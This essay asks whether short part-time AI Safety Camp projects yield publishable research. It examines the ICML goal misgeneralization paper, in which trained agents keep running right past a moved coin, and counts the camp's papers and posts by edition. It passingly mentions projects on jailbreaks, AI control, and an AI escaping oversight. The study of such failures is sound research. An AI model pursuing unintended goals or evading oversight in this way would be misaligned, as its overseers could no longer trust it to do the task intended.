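# Can Short Part-Time AI Safety Camp Projects Produce Publishable Research?

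## How a camp project works and what counts as publishable

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is an online, part-time research programme. Participants, many of them newcomers, work in small teams for about three months, each team on a single project in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Volunteers ran the first camp in 2018, and the eleventh ran from January to April 2026. The best-known result is a paper on goal misgeneralization, which occurs when a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal. That work began at the 2021 camp and appeared in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Whether other teams can achieve something similar depends a good deal on how many hours they put into a project and on what counts as publishable.

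### From proposal to presentation

Every project begins with a research lead (called a "project lead" in recent editions), who proposes it, writes its plan and then works on it with the team. For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp took proposals until 28 September 2025. The organisers offered everyone who applied on time at least one call, commented on the drafts, and judged only the revised versions, due three weeks later. They asked how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, and whether a remote team could do it in three months. For very ambitious plans, they suggested choosing a smaller sub-goal for the camp. They ruled out any project they expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety. They also wanted some assurance that the lead had the skill and time to complete the project.

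Project leads need little research experience by academic standards. A year of a PhD is enough, as is a research internship at an AI safety organisation or a completed research programme. An earlier round of the camp counts as a research programme, so a newcomer can join a team one winter and lead one the next. Leads of campaigning projects must have overseen that kind of work or show a solid plan for recruiting people who have. Leads don't need an original idea, but they must understand the idea and cite whoever had it first. Every lead must also put in at least 10 hours a week. In its call for the 2024 edition, AI Safety Camp described the lead as contributing to the work like everyone else on the team, which supervisors don't usually do.

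Project leads then choose their teams from applicants. AI Safety Camp put 27 public projects on its website on 1 November 2025, and people had until 23 November to apply. The leads reviewed the applications for their own projects and had until 21 December to decide. Their requirements varied widely. One lead, whose project would elicit rare and dangerous behaviour from AI agents, wanted statistics and experience with machine-learning software. Another, planning a report on the psychological risks of chatbots, welcomed entry-level researchers. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) gives a rough idea of the competition, citing acceptance rates near 20% for part-time remote programmes and 3–10% for selective full-time ones.

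After an opening weekend in January, the teams met weekly and otherwise set their own hours, with each member working 10 hours a week. The work ran from 12 January to 19 April, and the organisers tentatively scheduled an online conference for the final presentations a few days later. Some teams continue after that, which can give them time to finish a paper. The organisers advise people not to promise this at the start, but encourage it when a team works well together.

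Many projects never aim at a paper. AI Safety Camp's project summaries for 2026 include a YouTube channel with a target of 1,000 subscribers and an outreach drive to artists, teachers and religious leaders. Sean Herrington, whose project looks for the smallest set of assumptions that human extinction from AI would require, expected to produce one or more posts on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the field's discussion. Joel Christoph, who proposed to simulate markets in permits for large AI training runs, promised a short working paper, code and a checklist for regulators. The share of projects that lead to papers therefore depends on whether the count includes projects like the YouTube channel.

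### From a retreat to an online programme

In February 2018, the camp's founders wrote in their proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp* (Kristoffersson et al., 2018), that "the goal is primarily research output". They planned several months of online preparation at five to ten hours a week, then two weeks together in person to turn exploratory work into first drafts. Their worked example of success ended with a paper at a workshop of NIPS (now NeurIPS), another leading machine-learning conference. Of five groups, they expected three to leave with initial results and a draft that expert advisers found promising.

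They also acknowledged that the short format would favor incremental research, because a suitable question had to be tractable, close to existing work and easy to split among several people. They accepted this partly because they hoped to produce researchers who would take bigger risks later.

The first camp took place on Gran Canaria that April. Co-organisers Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen reported that they accepted 25 people, four of whom could not come. They said five teams prepared online for about six weeks, then worked in person for ten days. By June one team was writing a paper and another had won funding to continue, but the organisers thought it was too soon to say whether three promising drafts would follow. For the second camp, in Prague in October 2018, AI Safety Camp gave the aim as a research paper, an extensive blog post or a code repository, which is looser than requiring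 a paper.

Later editions moved online. In 2022 established researchers proposed projects and mentored the teams, but such researchers are few and busy, so a programme that depends on them cannot grow much. From 2023 the organisers switched to the present design, in which less senior research leads bring their own projects. Another reason for the change was that research leads could take over much of the work on team applications, which AI Safety Camp described as the most time-intensive part of running the programme.

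One concern is that inexperienced leads will be guiding inexperienced members. Linsefors has answered that planning and running one project is much easier than mentoring people in general, and that a written plan and the time the lead puts in largely make up for the lead's lack of seniority. That seems plausible for getting a project done, but it is less clear that a plan and the lead's time can replace what a beginner usually gets from a senior co-author, such as a sense of which results referees will find new.

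The move online also had a drawback. Kristoffersson and colleagues had argued that people can explore a question part-time and remotely, but that finishing a project often takes intensive communication, which is easier in person. A team without a retreat has to finish its project in spare hours or after the camp ends.

### How much work fits into a project

Four or five people working 10 hours a week for 12 weeks put in 480 to 600 hours, or 12 to 15 person-weeks of 40 hours each. The 2026 calendar allowed 14 weeks, which raises the range to between 14 and 17.5 person-weeks if nobody missed a week.

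This is only a central figure, because team size and hours have both varied. AI Safety Camp counted 251 participants in 74 teams over its first eight editions, or about 3.4 per team, while the 2024 edition had 130 people on 26 projects, or five per project. The 2024 minimum was 5 hours a week per person. At that minimum, a team of four or five would have put in 6 to 7.5 person-weeks over 12 weeks, half the central figure.

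Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, guessed that a camp team's 2023 report on "soft optimization" (roughly, having an AI pursue a goal less than all-out) had taken 24 person-weeks, assuming four people worked half-time. A team member who had worked about 10 hours a week thought this was far too high and put the total at 12 to 15 person-weeks. The member added that the team were beginners who had spent a lot of that time learning the topic. Steiner (2022), who interviewed participants and mentors, mentions about a hundred hours of work in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which fits one member's share better than a whole team's.

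If learning takes a third of the time, 8 to 10 person-weeks remain for the research, including the writing. But members can probably do more in an hour than they could in 2018, at least in projects that are mostly coding. Martin Leitgab, who led a 2026 project on measuring the preferences of language models, encouraged members to use AI coding tools as long as they tested the output.

For comparison, LASR Labs, a London programme that exists to get papers written and submitted, puts three or four people on a project full-time for 13 weeks under an experienced supervisor. That is 39 to 52 person-weeks, more than three times the working time of a camp project. LASR Labs reports that NeurIPS accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. To reach the same level, a camp team would seem to need a much narrower question, a lead who has already done part of the work, or months of further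 work after April. For its twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp budgets up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute, which leaves little room for experiments that involve training large models.

### What counts as publishable

A peer-reviewed paper is one that a journal or the main track of a conference has accepted. Acceptance shows that a few referees who know the field found the work new, sound and clear enough to publish. It does not show that the result is important or will replicate. Rejection shows even less, since selective venues turn away plenty of competent work.

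Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference. Their referees usually review less strictly and accept unfinished work more readily, so acceptance mainly shows that someone outside the team thought the idea deserved discussion. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on arXiv, without peer review. It shows that the team completed a write-up that others can cite, which is an achievement after three months of part-time work, but readers have to judge the quality for themselves.

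Forum posts don't have to pass any review before they appear. Readers can review them afterwards in the comments, as referees would, and on popular posts they sometimes do it well. But many posts get no such scrutiny. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page, which collects posts from and about the camp, lists quite a few with no comments.

In the strict sense, publishable work is work that a journal or a main conference track would accept. The founders used the word more broadly, since their model of success was a workshop paper. The choice of definition can change the answer from "yes" to "rarely", and people who argue about the camp do not always say which one they are using.

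### What peer review shows

In early 2024, when the camp was short of money, Kwa questioned the quality of its recent editions, partly because they had produced few publications. He regarded peer review as a basic check that work is real, meaning that it is novel, well communicated and above some minimum standard. He limited this claim to subjects that reviewers already care about, and thought interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, was becoming one of them. He also valued conferences for meeting people and getting a feel for the field.

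Ellen disagreed about what the publication record meant. He argued that most of the AI safety research people now consider groundbreaking did not first appear in a peer-reviewed journal, and that selective venues do not necessarily select for research that would help prevent human extinction. Teams had produced the papers without the organisers ever pushing them toward such venues.

These positions conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Kwa is discussing what readers can infer from acceptance, while Ellen mostly argues that they can infer little from its absence, particularly when a team never submitted anything. But Ellen's point that some celebrated work skipped peer review does not show that work that skips it is likely to be good. Other specialists have spent years reading the celebrated pieces, which is typically not true of a newcomer's forum post. When Ellen suggested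 that somebody look through the camp's posts and judge the thinking in them, Kwa replied that he had neither the time nor the expertise, because the posts covered so many different areas. Referees can help here because their verdicts, though noisy, spare other readers from having to become experts in each topic.

Kwa's limit on his own claim also matters, because some camp projects start from premises that few academic referees share or have even encountered. When such a paper is rejected, the reason may be a poor fit with the venue more than poor reasoning. This excuse is much weaker for an ordinary machine-learning experiment.

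### Three questions that the debate merges

Kwa doubted the camp's quality based on a short list of recent papers, and Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value comes from the skills people gain. Both could be right, because they were addressing slightly different questions.

One case is enough to show that a camp project can lead to a publishable paper, as long as the paper grew out of the project. The ICML paper is the natural candidate, but readers would still want to know how much of the work the team did during the camp rather than afterwards, and what help it had.

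One success is almost no evidence of how often camp projects lead to publishable research. Estimating that rate also requires counting the failures and deciding how to treat projects that weren't meant to produce a paper. Papers take time to appear, so a count made soon after a camp will be too low. The count should include only direct output, meaning work from the camp project itself and its continuation by the same team. Former participants' publications on other topics are alumni research, for which the camp can claim much less credit.

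Whether papers measure the camp's value depends on what the camp is for, and the organisers' account of that has changed. In 2018 they emphasised research output, but when raising money for the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp called itself "primarily a learning-by-doing training program". If training is the purpose, the evidence that matters is what participants went on to do, and above all how that differs from what they would have done without the camp. A sceptic might find the change of purpose convenient, but Ellen would still use papers as a sanity check. He said that a fall in the relative number of papers, grants and jobs from one edition to the next would have concerned him.

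## How one camp project became an ICML paper

The ICML paper began as one of six projects at the 2021 camp, which ran online for four months. AI Safety Camp listed three team members, Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, and one external collaborator, Lauro Langosco. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Agents often stop working properly when they meet something they never saw in training. The team instead wanted examples of goal misgeneralization, which researchers had described in theory but not yet demonstrated. The team called it an "objective robustness failure" at the time.

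### From the camp to the conference

The team posted a preprint, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, on 28 May 2021. Almost four weeks later, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) presented the experiments on LessWrong in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. Langosco and Sharkey presented a version of the work at an ICML workshop that year, under the same title as the preprint. In July 2022, nearly 14 months after the preprint, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) presented it at the main conference as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

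The team changed between the camp and the ICML paper. Lee Sharkey, who shares first authorship of the paper with Langosco and Koch, started the camp on a different team. He, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick were trying to work out what individual neurons respond to in an agent that plays the game CoinRun. Sharkey later suggested CoinRun for what became the best-known goal misgeneralization experiment, and by June, Koch and Langosco were crediting him as a collaborator. He most likely met them through the camp and took the idea of using CoinRun from his first team's project. Le is credited in the June post but is not one of the five ICML authors.

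The main contributors already had some experience. Koch, who describes himself as a co-leader of the project, graduated from Yale in applied mathematics in 2019 and had worked on technical AI safety since then. Sharkey (2021) lists a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for research on interpreting artificial agents. So at least one of them had outside funding for closely related work while the camp was running.

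### The coin experiment

CoinRun is a platform game from Procgen, a set of arcade-like games that generate new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few levels. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game.

In training, the coin always sat at the far right, next to a wall. The team trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, until they reached the coin reliably. Then they moved the coin to a random spot the agents could reach. The agents avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles as competently as before, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across training runs with ten different random seeds.

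As long as the coin is at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the goal the designers had in mind. Going right is probably easier to learn. The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. Goal misgeneralization therefore differs from the more familiar problem of a badly chosen reward, where an agent scores highly by doing something the designers didn't want. Once the coin moves, the CoinRun agent scores badly even on the reward it was trained with.

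The team also tested how easily they could prevent the failure. They trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels, and 2% was enough to make a large difference. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, read the chart in the June post as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. Larger shares reduced them further. Shimi also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. He suspected that a few displaced coins might teach an agent that going right isn't enough before it can do anything better.

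The agents do not seem to have ignored the coin entirely. An agent that pays no attention to the coin will still sometimes bump into it, and the team measured how often by making the coin invisible. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In the first maze experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the team put the cheese somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner.

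In a second maze, the goal's position was random, so the mouse had to recognise it by sight. The mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The June 2021 post reports the same preference for colour when the mouse was trained on a yellow gem and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem.

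The third game, Keys and Chests, rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in a corner of the screen.

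One training run took about 30 hours on a V100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. If each of these four experiments needed ten runs, one per seed, they took about 1,200 GPU hours in total, not counting the agents trained with randomly placed coins. The $1,000 the camp now budgets per project would cover this only if a GPU hour cost less than about 83 cents. The team had money from the camp and from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

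### How readers received it

The June post received 63 points on LessWrong and some detailed comments. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, called the work great and asked for short clips that people could share. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, later devoted one to the experiments. Rohin Shah highlighted the post in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, and wrote that he was glad "these experiments have finally been run". Shah had advised the team, so his praise is not entirely independent, but he was in a good position to know that nobody had run such experiments before.

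The most critical comment came from Jacob Hilton. He accepted that the agent was heading for the end of the level, but he questioned how the team had used published interpretability tools to see whether it valued the coin. Hilton pointed out that they had tested the model on a slightly different version of CoinRun from the one it was trained on, so the test conditions differed more from its training than they had realised. He also suggested several checks that would make the result easier to interpret. Newcomers with a preprint seldom get a review this specific, and the team received it a year before the paper appeared at ICML.

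### What the ICML version added

By June 2021 the team had the central idea and the main demonstrations, but lacked a precise account of what it means for an agent to pursue a goal. In the preprint they relied on the intuition that people can tell what goal an agent is pursuing by watching it, and wrote that a formal definition "fell outside the scope of this project".

The ICML paper has one. It uses a distinction that Laurent Orseau and others had drawn in 2018 between agents, which act to reach some goal, and devices, which follow a fixed rule linking what they observe to what they do. Take a trajectory τ, meaning the record of what a system did in one episode. One can ask how probable τ would be if the system were an agent, averaging over the goals R that it might have, and how probable τ would be if it were a device, averaging over the possible rules d:

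P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over all goals R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) · P(d), summed over all rules d

A system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and P(τ | agent) is, on average, greater than P(τ | device). That is, it fails at the intended task but still appears to pursue some goal.

The definition got a small test on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were the squares that the system could reach, and the possible devices were rules that react only to the kind of square directly ahead. Langosco and colleagues report these results (the logarithms are negative, and values closer to zero mean a more probable trajectory):

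| Behaviour | log P(τ given agent) | log P(τ given device) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | −5.7 | −20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | −14.1 | −30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost when it starts somewhere new | −72 | −69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | −10.5 | −30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation classifies only the lost system as not acting like an agent. It can't distinguish the second row from the fourth, so the definition also needs the condition about low reward. But the test was easy, because the trajectories came from simple scripts written to fit the four descriptions rather than from a neural network. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice people still judge the CoinRun agent by watching it.

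The team also varied the cheese maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, rather than always in the corner itself, and made the region larger from one agent to the next. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. This surprised the team a little, because by then the corner was a poor guide to where the cheese was.

The analysis of the CoinRun agent also became much more thorough. The agent has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward to help train the actor. In the June post, Koch and Langosco had followed the critic's estimate through a single episode, and Shimi had asked whether they had tried more. For the ICML paper, the team compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible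 made no significant difference.

They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. It kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. If the actor simply did what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall, where the critic's estimate was highest. So the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to get the coin. In one way this finding is more interesting than the original demonstration, because it means a correct critic would not guarantee a correct actor.

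### Who did what

The ICML paper's statement of contributions makes it possible to separate the camp's work from what came later. Koch and Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating the failure. Sharkey suggested using Procgen and thought of the coin experiment. Those three and Pfau set up and trained the CoinRun agent, Langosco and Pfau modified the games, and Langosco ran the experiments that varied the positions of the coin and the cheese. Sharkey designed and ran the tests of the actor and the critic with Langosco's help.

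David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, joined after the preprint, which already cited some of his work. He proposed the maze experiment with the growing region and the definition based on agents and devices, and he contributed a lot to the writing and presentation. Orseau joined later still and ran the gridworld test to a specification by Langosco and Krueger, but by then the ICML deadline for adding authors had passed. Langosco and colleagues wrote that his contributions were "worthy of authorship", and the slides for their ICML talk list him with the other authors.

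The team also had good advice. They thanked Shah, who worked at DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger for guidance throughout the project. Hubinger had co-written the 2019 paper that set out much of the underlying theory. The idea for the cheese maze came from one of his forum posts, and the idea for Keys and Chests came from one by Matthew Barnett. Chiswick, from Sharkey's first team, helped adapt the training code. He had already studied procedurally generated games at the previous camp.

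Only two of the five ICML authors, Koch and Pfau, were on the team the camp originally listed. In the acknowledgements, the authors nevertheless thank the camp's organisers for bringing them together. That seems fair for the four who worked on the preprint, but nothing in the statement of contributions suggests that the camp brought in Krueger.

### How the result held up

Later work has mostly built on the paper, though one study corrected it. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the second maze and traced much of the apparent preference for colour to the colour channel (red, green or blue) that an agent happened to use to detect its goal. With some pairs of objects, changing only the random seed could switch the preference to shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation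 in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour in their own mazes, and developed a way to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts, Krueger and colleagues (2025) proved that training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score avoids goal misgeneralisation in an idealised setting. They also found that this training reduces it in practice.

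Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed a flaw in the original set-up. The agents see a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent choosing between a red line and a yellow gem therefore often couldn't see the line. The ICML referees either missed this or didn't think it important. I wouldn't expect most referees to find it, because finding it requires running the code. The flaw doesn't affect the coin experiment.

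### Starting a paper and finishing one

The case shows that a camp project can start a paper that a top conference accepts. It supports a somewhat stronger claim about lesser forms of publication, because the team had a preprint and an accepted workshop paper within months of the camp's start. The camp's founders had described this kind of success in 2018.

This paper took more than another year, a new co-author with much more experience, and several new experiments, so the case does not show that three or four part-time months are enough to finish a main-conference paper. It is hard to say whether ICML would have accepted the preprint as it stood. The preprint already included the demonstrations, but it had no formal definition and a weaker analysis of why the agent behaved as it did, and referees could well have objected to both.

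Still, the timeline may understate what the team achieved at the camp. People who describe this work usually focus on the coin experiment, which the team had finished by the time of the preprint. The International AI Safety Report (2026), for instance, uses it as the example of goal misgeneralization. Judging from later papers, the formal definition seems to have been less useful to others. Even Abdel Sadek and colleagues formalised the problem differently. So the team's later work may have mattered more for getting the paper accepted than for its influence.

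The project also had advantages that most camp teams can't count on. Other people had already suggested two of the experiments, the games and much of the training code were freely available, and anyone could see the main result in a short video. The question was popular enough that Koch and Langosco had both thought of it, and Shah and others were preparing their own paper on goal misgeneralization. Somebody would probably have run a similar experiment soon without the camp. The camp seems to have sped up the work, provided some money and brought Sharkey together with the others.

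Finally, people discuss this project because it succeeded. A fairer test would be to choose a project before knowing how it turned out. Someone choosing that way from the 2021 camp could just as easily have picked the team trying to divide neural networks into interpretable modules. That team ran out of time before it could put its results together.

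## What other camp projects have published

The organisers' public spreadsheet of work from the camp's first nine editions, from 2018 to 2024, gives some idea of how unusual the ICML paper is. Excluding one duplicate and five placeholders for posts that teams still meant to write, it has 78 entries: 12 finished papers, 2 drafts of papers, 11 pieces of software and 53 posts (one of which is a video).

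### The organisers' records

The table below leaves out the two drafts and counts each paper once, at the highest grade in the spreadsheet.

| Edition | Peer-reviewed papers | Workshop papers | Preprints | Software | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2018) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (2018) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 (2019) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 (2020) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 (2021) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
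| 6 (2022) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 7 (2022) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 (2023) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 9 (2024) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

The ICML paper is one of the four peer-reviewed papers. Another, on reinforcement learning in environments that react to how an agent is disposed to choose, took even longer. Linsefors and three teammates started it at the first camp in early 2018, and NeurIPS accepted it for a spotlight presentation in 2021. The remaining two appeared in journals. One, by Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk, is about how AI policy gets made. The other proposes "soft maximin", a cautious way for agents with several objectives to trade them off. Two of the three workshop papers appeared at the same AI safety workshop in 2019.

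Some of these grades are out of date. NeurIPS accepted one of the 2024 preprints, on a defence against harmful fine-tuning, for its main conference later that year. That makes at least five peer-reviewed papers, three of them at leading machine learning conferences. In its early 2025 funding appeal, AI Safety Camp named these five and two of the workshop papers.

At least one entry overstates a paper's status. It lists a paper from the 2024 edition as under review for the main ICLR 2024 conference, but the submission deadline had passed months before that camp began. The wording probably comes from the header that the conference's template prints on every submission.

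The larger problem is that only about 40 of the 74 teams from the first eight editions have an entry in the spreadsheet. The organisers ask people to add their own work, so the other teams may have produced nothing public, or nobody may have added it. The spreadsheet lists eight finished papers from the 74 teams, or one for every nine teams, and four of the eight passed full peer review. Both counts are minimums, and some of the 74 teams never intended to write a paper.

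However, the camp cannot take full credit for everything on the list. Justin Shovelain estimated that only about a quarter of the work on one post was part of the first camp. Ellen thought Adam Shimi, whose team wrote two series of posts on what makes a system goal-directed, would probably have written about as much without the camp.

### Whether the rate has fallen

Kwa looked at the papers in the camp's funding appeal in January 2024 and found that all but two dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two was in what he called a second-tier journal and the other was at a NeurIPS workshop. He counted 52 participants in the latest edition and thought the publication rate was pretty poor, especially since the 2022 and 2023 teams had both had time to publish.

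Kwa seems to have dated the ICML paper by its 2021 preprint. That is fair for judging the quality of the later editions, because the project began in 2021. By the same reasoning, the journal paper shouldn't count fully as recent work either, since the spreadsheet lists work by the multi-objective team under three consecutive editions, starting in 2021.

Lucius Bushnaq, a former participant who had donated €5,000 to the camp, replied that the list had only eight papers in total, going back to 2018, so the rate didn't seem to have dropped much. A rough calculation supports him. Six papers in the four years from 2018 to 2021 is 1.5 a year, so at a constant rate one would expect three in 2022 and 2023. If papers arrive independently of each other, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is

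e⁻³ × (1 + 3 + 3²/2) ≈ 0.42.

Two papers would therefore be equally unremarkable whether the rate had stayed the same or halved. If it had halved, the chance of seeing at least two would be about 0.44. The list is too short to show whether the rate changed.

Kwa's comparison with 52 participants is also a little unfair, because teams write papers together. At the camp's average of 3.4 people per team, 52 participants make about 15 teams. But editions up to then averaged about 31 participants. If editions were getting larger, a constant number of papers a year would mean fewer papers per team, which Bushnaq's reply doesn't address.

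Ellen, who didn't think selective venues mattered much, replied that forum posts should count too and pointed Kwa to the spreadsheet, which then had about 50 entries. Counting posts makes the later editions look more productive, since the sixth and eighth account for 28 of the 53. But the number of posts depends heavily on how a team divides its writing. A team that studied modularity in neural networks has four entries for one line of work, and another has three for its stories about how AI might go wrong. Someone would have to read the posts to know whether the later teams did more research or just published in smaller pieces.

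The ninth edition, in 2024, was under way when this exchange took place. It had 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. The spreadsheet has four finished papers from it, as many as from the previous four editions together, but they came from only two of its 26 projects. One of those two teams wrote the NeurIPS paper on fine-tuning, the kind of result Kwa had found missing, so it would now be hard to argue that the camp stopped producing conference papers after 2021.

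### One post compared with another

Kwa also made the only close comparison of a camp team's output with the labour it took. He chose the 2023 team's post on soft optimization because he understood the area and it cited one of his own posts. He judged the team's post a bit lower in both quality and volume than his, which had taken 9 person-weeks. He thought even his own post was not quite good enough to publish, although it might develop into a workshop paper.

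How bad this looks for the team depends on how many hours it worked, which is disputed. Kwa estimates 24 person-weeks, which would mean the team did 2.7 times as much work as he did for a slightly weaker result. The team member estimates 12 to 15, which lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 1.7, or to about 1 without the time the team spent learning the subject, perhaps a third of the total.

The member's figure seems more reliable because it comes from someone who did the work. But inexperience can't explain the whole difference. Kwa had no training in probability theory or statistics either, and said he had been somewhat lucky to find a topic that didn't require it. He was also comparing his own work with someone else's. The comparison suggests that camp members aren't very inefficient once they know the subject, and that a first project can end before they have much time to use what they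 learned.

### The 2025 edition

In September 2025, more than four months after its tenth edition (AISC10) ended, AI Safety Camp published summaries of the edition's 27 projects and their outputs. Four belong to the camp's "Stop/Pause AI" group and mostly involve campaigning or education, such as handing out flyers in San Francisco. The table shows how far the other 23 had got toward a paper.

| Furthest stage reported by September 2025 | Research projects |
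|---|---|
| Paper submitted to a main conference | 1 |
| Other paper | 3 |
| Abstract of a paper, but only code and a post among the outputs | 1 |
| Workshop submission, but no paper among the outputs | 1 |
| Posts, code, talks or other outputs | 17 |

Four of the 23 research projects (17%) listed a paper, or five (22%) if we count the one that gave only an abstract. The organisers wrote that a number of projects had led to published papers, but none of the entries lists a journal, conference or workshop that had accepted one. The true share may also be lower, because AI Safety Camp had announced 32 projects for this edition. If the five missing projects were all research projects that produced no paper, the figures fall to 14% and 18%.

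A team of four wrote the paper submitted to a main conference, AAAI. They studied how language models use punctuation by interfering with the models' internal processing and observing what changed. GPT-2, an older model, relied heavily on punctuation marks in several of its layers. A DeepSeek model did so in only one layer, and Google's Gemma did not do so in any. A question of this size suits a camp because a small team can run the same test on several freely available models, and any clear difference between them is a result.

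Another team asked whether language models update their beliefs according to Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. They created a score for how closely a model follows the rule and tested models from five families. Larger and more capable models followed it more closely. The team's paper is on OpenReview, a site many conferences and workshops use for peer review, which suggests they submitted it somewhere.

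The third paper is a survey of representation engineering, a set of methods for finding and changing how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. According to its title, the project was meant to evaluate AI safety across languages, so the team either changed direction or wrote the survey along the way. A survey suits a short project because it needs little computing power and a team can divide up the reading.

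Abram Demski, an established researcher on the theory of agents, led the project behind the fourth paper, on trust. He gave weekly talks and met each of his four students individually. The students helped him revise a paper setting out his approach, and two became co-authors. The paper counts as a publication for them, but it is weak evidence of what a team of newcomers can produce, since the ideas were Demski's.

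The project with only an abstract studied whether models plan ahead by choosing a later word first and then writing toward it. The team tested two versions of a small Gemma model on programming tasks and found that it often improvised, even where earlier work had reported planning in other models. The same team's second project, on the errors of a popular interpretability tool, got stuck when they couldn't train a model they needed. So one team can have a success and a failure in the same three months, and a count by project misses the failure.

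Two of the 23 projects were about jailbreaks or AI control. One of them produced the workshop submission. The team submitted it in mid-February, about six weeks after starting, and spent the next two months on further experiments.

Some of the remaining teams had results but little written output, so writing may have been a bigger obstacle for them than research. One returned to soft optimization and compared several methods in two settings. In both, its versions of a method that theorists like but few people have tested did better than the usual approach. That sounds like the core of a workshop paper, but the only output listed is a short talk. Another team found that leading language models can form and test hypotheses about invented scientific laws, though not yet reliably, and listed slides and a talk.

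A count made in September 2025 also leaves out any later papers, and several of the 2025 teams planned to continue. One team, which wants to build AI systems with a virtuous character, intended to publish at least three papers.

It is earlier still for the 2026 edition, which ended in April. Judging by the plans AI Safety Camp published, a paper was often not the main goal. Ananthi Al Ramiah's team planned survey experiments on how to build public support for responsible AI, but it aimed to produce a handbook for campaigners and funders. Matt Farr had a better starting point for a paper because he already had a position paper on how AI systems might escape oversight by changing what they run on. A Tokyo conference had accepted an earlier version.

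Comparisons between editions are also less reliable because AI tools have made papers much easier to write, so a preprint from 2026 is weaker evidence of effort or skill than one from 2021. One of the 2025 teams worked on automating safety research and contributed a template to the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that carries out and writes up research.

### Hours or supervision

LASR Labs gives its teams more time and an experienced supervisor, so we can't tell from its success at NeurIPS which matters more. SPAR is a more useful comparison because, like the camp, it is part-time and remote, but it has professional mentors. They include Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. If SPAR teams published much more often than camp teams that put in similar hours, supervision would be the most likely reason,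 although SPAR might also attract stronger applicants.

Established researchers mentored the teams in the camp's sixth edition, in 2022. That edition produced more posts than any other but only one finished paper, for a workshop. The mentors may have helped people find something worth writing about, but the teams still didn't have the months it takes to turn a post into a conference paper.

More hours don't guarantee a paper either. The largest team in 2025 listed 23 people, who were trying to work out how a model predicts the next number in a series. If all 23 had worked the 10 hours a week that AI Safety Camp asks for, they would have put in 69 person-weeks over 12 weeks, more than a LASR Labs team does. They produced an intermediate report with preliminary results. Some members probably worked much less than that, and 23 part-time people are hard to coordinate, so their hours were worth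 less than the same number from four people working full-time.

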